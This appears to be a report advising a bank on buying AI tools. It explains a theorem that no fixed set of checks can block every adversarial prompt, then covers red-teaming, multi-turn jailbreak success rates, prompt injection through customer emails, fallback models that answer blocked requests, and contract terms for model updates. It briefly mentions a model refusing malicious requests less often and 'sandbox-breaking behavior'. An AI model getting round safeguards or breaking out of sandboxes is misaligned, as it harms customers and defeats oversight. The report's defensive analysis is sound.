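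Let *C* stand for the checks. *C*(T, p) equals 1 if the statement *T* is true and *C* can verify it with the proof *p*. The main theorem is that for any *C* there is a true statement *T* for which

C(T, p) ≠ 1 for every proof p.

To prove it, Vassilev takes a forbidden prompt *x* and lets *T* be the statement "every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n*". The argument then has four steps:

1. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because adding harmless words to one of them makes another.
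2. Only finitely many programs have length *n* or less, and each outputs at most one forbidden prompt. *T* is therefore true for infinitely many prompts.
3. Now imagine a program that searches through all forbidden prompts and all proofs, and outputs the first *x* for which *C* confirms *T*. Only the number *n* in this program changes, and writing it down takes about log₂ n bits. For large *n*, the program is much shorter than *n*.
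4. If this program ever output a prompt, a short program would have produced something that, according to *T*, no short program can produce. That is a contradiction, so *C* can never confirm *T*.

Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will get past any policy, but this step is less convincing than the theorem. The statement that *C* cannot confirm is about the length of the shortest program that produces a prompt, not about whether the prompt is harmful, and a filter can block a prompt without knowing that length. For example, a finite set of rules could refuse every prompt. Nobody could get past it, although the assistant would be useless. The conclusion seems to need a further assumption, such as that the system must keep answering legitimate requests that closely resemble harmful ones.

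Vassilev also gives a version of the theorem for real systems, which can take only a limited amount of text at once. In one of the two cases in that proof, *T* is false for every forbidden prompt, so the theorem holds even though no attack has succeeded. His practical argument is stronger. The limits on text length are now so large that nobody has the resources to test every possible prompt.

NIST reads the proof as ruling out any claim that a fixed set of guardrails resists all adversarial prompts. If the supplier's brochure called its filter "unbreakable", the bank could cite this reading. The studies of adapted attacks would be better evidence, though, because they tested actual defences.

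The proof gives attackers no method for finding a successful prompt, and it doesn't show how likely they are to succeed or what resources they would need. Updates can still help, since a prompt that worked against the old rules may fail against new ones. The proof doesn't cover data poisoning or weight theft, which don't go through the prompt. It also applies only to systems that contain something to protect. If the account database gives the assistant access only to the account of the customer who wrote the email, a cleverly worded email can't make it reveal another customer's balance.

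NIST recommends red teams that constantly look for new adversarial prompts, updates that block the ones they find, and preparations to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. Vassilev says the goal is to make finding a new attack cost more than attackers can afford. For the bank, this means asking for the supplier's testing schedule and recovery plan as well as its latest test result.

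### After a model update

The supplier tested the assistant in spring, but the AI developer has since replaced the underlying model, so the result applies to a version that the supplier no longer sells.

New models will keep coming out. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, and seven weeks later Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported on two more. One of them, Claude Fable 5.2, passes some requests to older models. For instance, Opus 4.8 answers when Fable 5.2's safeguards block a request about cybersecurity. The supplier should therefore know every model that can answer the bank's customers, not just the main one.

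An update can make a model better in one respect and worse in another. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 resisted prompt injection at least as well as Opus 5, but in Anthropic's agent tests it refused users' malicious requests less often than any other model compared. Changing a model's settings can also affect its security. In Cisco's study, switching on the reasoning mode of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks from 88.3% to 43.5%. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) notes that the researchers found no public benchmark or model card that showed such variation.

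Cisco proposes that developers hold back a new version for review if its results on the most successful types of attack get worse by more than three percentage points. The supplier could adopt this rule, but it would need far more than 100 tries. If 2 of 100 attacks succeeded against the old version and 5 of 100 against the new one, the three-point rise could easily be due to chance. Chance would be an unlikely explanation if the counts were 20 and 50 out of 1,000.

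The bank can put its requirements for updates into the contract:

- The supplier tells the bank before it changes the model, its safeguards or any setting that affects them.
- It repeats the attack tests on the finished product and reports the attacker's access, the number of tries, the kinds of attack and whether it adapted them.
- It keeps the previous version available, so that the bank can return to it.
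- It tells the bank about any successful attack on another customer that could also work on the bank.

The fraud model needs slightly different terms because it changes every month. A full red-team exercise each time would probably cost too much. The supplier could run a short automated evasion and poisoning test after every retraining, and have people attack the model once or twice a year.

On the evidence so far, the bank could reasonably buy the fraud model if the supplier adds evasion to its risk assessment and tests for it before the contract starts. The bank should wait for an adaptive test of the assistant's current version. Until then, the assistant could draft replies for the bank's staff to check and send, with access to one customer's account at a time.
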